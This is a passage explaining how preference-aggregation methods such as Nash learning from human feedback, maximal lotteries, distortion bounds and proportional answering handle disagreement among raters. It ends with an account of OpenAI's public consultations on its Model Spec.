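| B | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| C | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Suppose a lottery chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its average margins are:

- against A: (c − b)/3
- against B: (a − c)/3
- against C: (b − a)/3

None of these can be negative in a maximal lottery, so c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a. All three must therefore be equal, so the lottery chooses each response a third of the time.

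Nash learning from human feedback reaches such a lottery through a game. The language model plays against versions of itself, and each side is rewarded for responses that a preference model predicts raters will choose over the other side's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

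Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. In one example, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote, so Nash learning always gives the fourth.

Liu and colleagues present the mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it occurs only when no response beats all the others. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider two responses, one of which is preferred by slightly more than half of the raters. Standard training and Nash learning both choose that response every time if there is no penalty for drifting. If 49 per cent of raters prefer the other response, the model never chooses it, but if two more raters in 100 switch to it, the model always does.

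A maximal lottery limits what a developer can achieve by adding responses. A new response can change the lottery only if raters like it at least as much, on average, as the current mixture. If they like it equally, the lottery can stay as it was. Under the Borda count, however, a response that nobody wants can change the winner, as candidate D did with the 21 voters.

The developer writes the prompts, recruits the raters and chooses the pairs of responses that train the preference model. The developer also chooses the starting language model, which generates the candidate responses. If that model would almost never write a certain kind of answer, raters will rarely see it, however much they would have liked it.

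### What comparisons can guarantee

Even an ideal method can't fully satisfy people without information about how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures the worst-case loss in satisfaction. It assumes that each rater's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1, and that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their satisfaction multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more consistently they choose the response they like better. If β is 5, a rater picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3 per cent of the time.

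If each rater makes one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee more than roughly 2/β of the highest possible average satisfaction when β is large, or about 40 per cent when β is 5. Nash learning almost exactly reaches this limit. Standard training without a drift penalty can guarantee at most about half as much when β is large, and perhaps less.

More consistent raters make the guarantee worse because inconsistency reveals how much people care. Suppose 51 raters value response X at 0.2 and response Y at 0, while 49 value Y at 1 and X at 0. Average satisfaction is about 0.1 with X and 0.49 with Y. If β is 5, the raters who slightly prefer X often choose Y, so X gets only 38 per cent of the vote and Y wins. If β is 25, they almost always choose X, which wins with 51 per cent.

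When developers limit drift, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best any model could achieve with the same amount of drift. The worst-case loss from standard training can then grow exponentially with β. These are extreme cases, and the two methods may perform similarly on ordinary prompts. The guarantee also covers only the responses in the pool, so a model that does well by this measure may still give poor answers if nobody included a good one.

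### Finding out who disagrees

Developers can recover some of the missing information by recording which kind of rater made each choice. Shirali and colleagues propose asking one rater of every type about each pair and keeping only the pairs on which they all agree.

Suppose one type of rater values y two points above z, and another values z one point above y. On average, y is half a point better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one rater of each type compares the two, both choose y 23.7 per cent of the time and both choose z 8.7 per cent of the time. The ratio of these figures is e¹, where the exponent is the sum of the two differences in value (2 − 1). The pairs on which the raters agree therefore reveal the average difference in value, which the overall vote share does not.

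The method discards a great deal of data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any loss function that trains the language model directly must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree if it is to reliably find the response with the highest average value. Developers can avoid discarding this data by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, but that costs more.

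The researchers tested the unanimity method on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model ordered 89.6 per cent of test pairs correctly by average value, compared with 93.9 per cent for the unanimity method. The modest gain suggests that standard training may often come close to the average even when tastes conflict, although length is much simpler than politics or religion.

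With enough data, the mix of pairs no longer changes which response this method favours. But the developer has to decide what counts as a type. Dividing raters by political party could give different results from dividing them by age or religion, and people who don't fit their assigned type will still have little influence.

Developers also choose whether to average raters' satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a satisfaction of 2 with one that gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first.

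### Giving each group a share

Another approach is to have the model give each group's favourite response in proportion to the group's size. If 51 per cent of raters rank a blunt answer first and 49 per cent a gentle one, the model would give the blunt answer 51 per cent of the time.

Ordinary comparison data may not be enough for this, because populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise vote shares. Suppose half the raters in one population rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. In a second population, half rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, but b is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the raters in the second.

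Head-to-head results limit how many raters can rank each response first, because anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every alternative. A response's share of first places therefore can't exceed its share in its weakest head-to-head contest. In Condorcet's cycle, that share is a third for each response. First places must add up to 100 per cent, so each of the three responses must be the favourite of exactly a third of the raters.

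Kim and colleagues use limits of this kind to estimate how first-place rankings could be split among the responses, then train the language model to match those splits as closely as possible. Every response that is somebody's favourite keeps some chance of appearing. The method also caps how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and the cap is lower for smaller groups.

Proportional answers suit questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 10 per cent of raters prefer a false medical claim, a strictly proportional model would repeat the claim to one user in ten. Kim and colleagues include a setting that gradually shifts the model from proportional answers towards always giving the Condorcet winner, so the developer must decide how much protection minorities get. The developer also decides which responses are available, and if a group's favourite is missing, the group's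 share goes to a response it likes less.

Developers can also avoid settling on one answer for everybody. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that train several reward models to represent different views. Such a system might show the user several answers, combine them into a consensus statement or follow the view the user selects. This gives some of the decision back to users, but the developer still chooses how many views to represent. Users who see only answers they already agree with may also become more set in their opinions.

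### Asking the public

Developers have also asked the public about the rules their models should follow. Meaning Alignment's *OpenAI x DFT* describes an early exercise that OpenAI paid for. The organisers recruited 500 people to represent the US population and focused on divisive subjects, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone seeking advice about abortion. They gathered the participants' "wisest" moral intuitions into a structure called a moral graph, which developers could use in training. Participants could contribute their own ideas, but the organisers chose the subjects and decided to look for wisdom instead of, say, popularity.

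OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes in detail a larger exercise about the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

OpenAI's staff chose the prompts, looking for cases where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they generated three responses meant to cover a realistic range of opinion and added one from GPT-4o. One response in the public dataset, hosted on Hugging Face, weighs several considerations about whether people should stop eating beef and concludes that the decision is personal. Participants ranked the four responses to each prompt, explained their choices and scored criteria that OpenAI had written. They could also write their own criteria.

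The changes to the Model Spec were not decided by vote. OpenAI first had a language model rank the same responses according to the existing rules, then compared its rankings with the participants'. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure depends partly on the responses, since it is easy to agree when one of the four is plainly bad. It also depends on the language model, whose earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

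The company then used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model suggested changes and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

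OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, postponed some, and set others aside for reasons of principle or practical difficulty. They were less willing to change higher-priority rules. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its rules on political content for a broad audience but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular people.

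There were serious reasons for caution, since participants judged single responses and may not have considered what would happen if a campaign used a chatbot to produce millions of personalised political messages. But the participants did not vote on the final proposals, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may have misunderstood what they wanted and that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback.

The participants therefore influenced the Model Spec, but OpenAI set the agenda at the start and held a veto at the end. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". The process would come closer to that aim if the public could add prompts, propose rules and vote on the final wording.

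Publishing the data at least lets outsiders check the company's conclusions. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released another OpenAI dataset, which pairs disputed prompts with written criteria for judging the responses. Scores based on these criteria predicted human rankings that the researchers had not used to produce the scores. Other researchers can combine the rankings differently, or give some criteria more weight, and see whether a different response wins.
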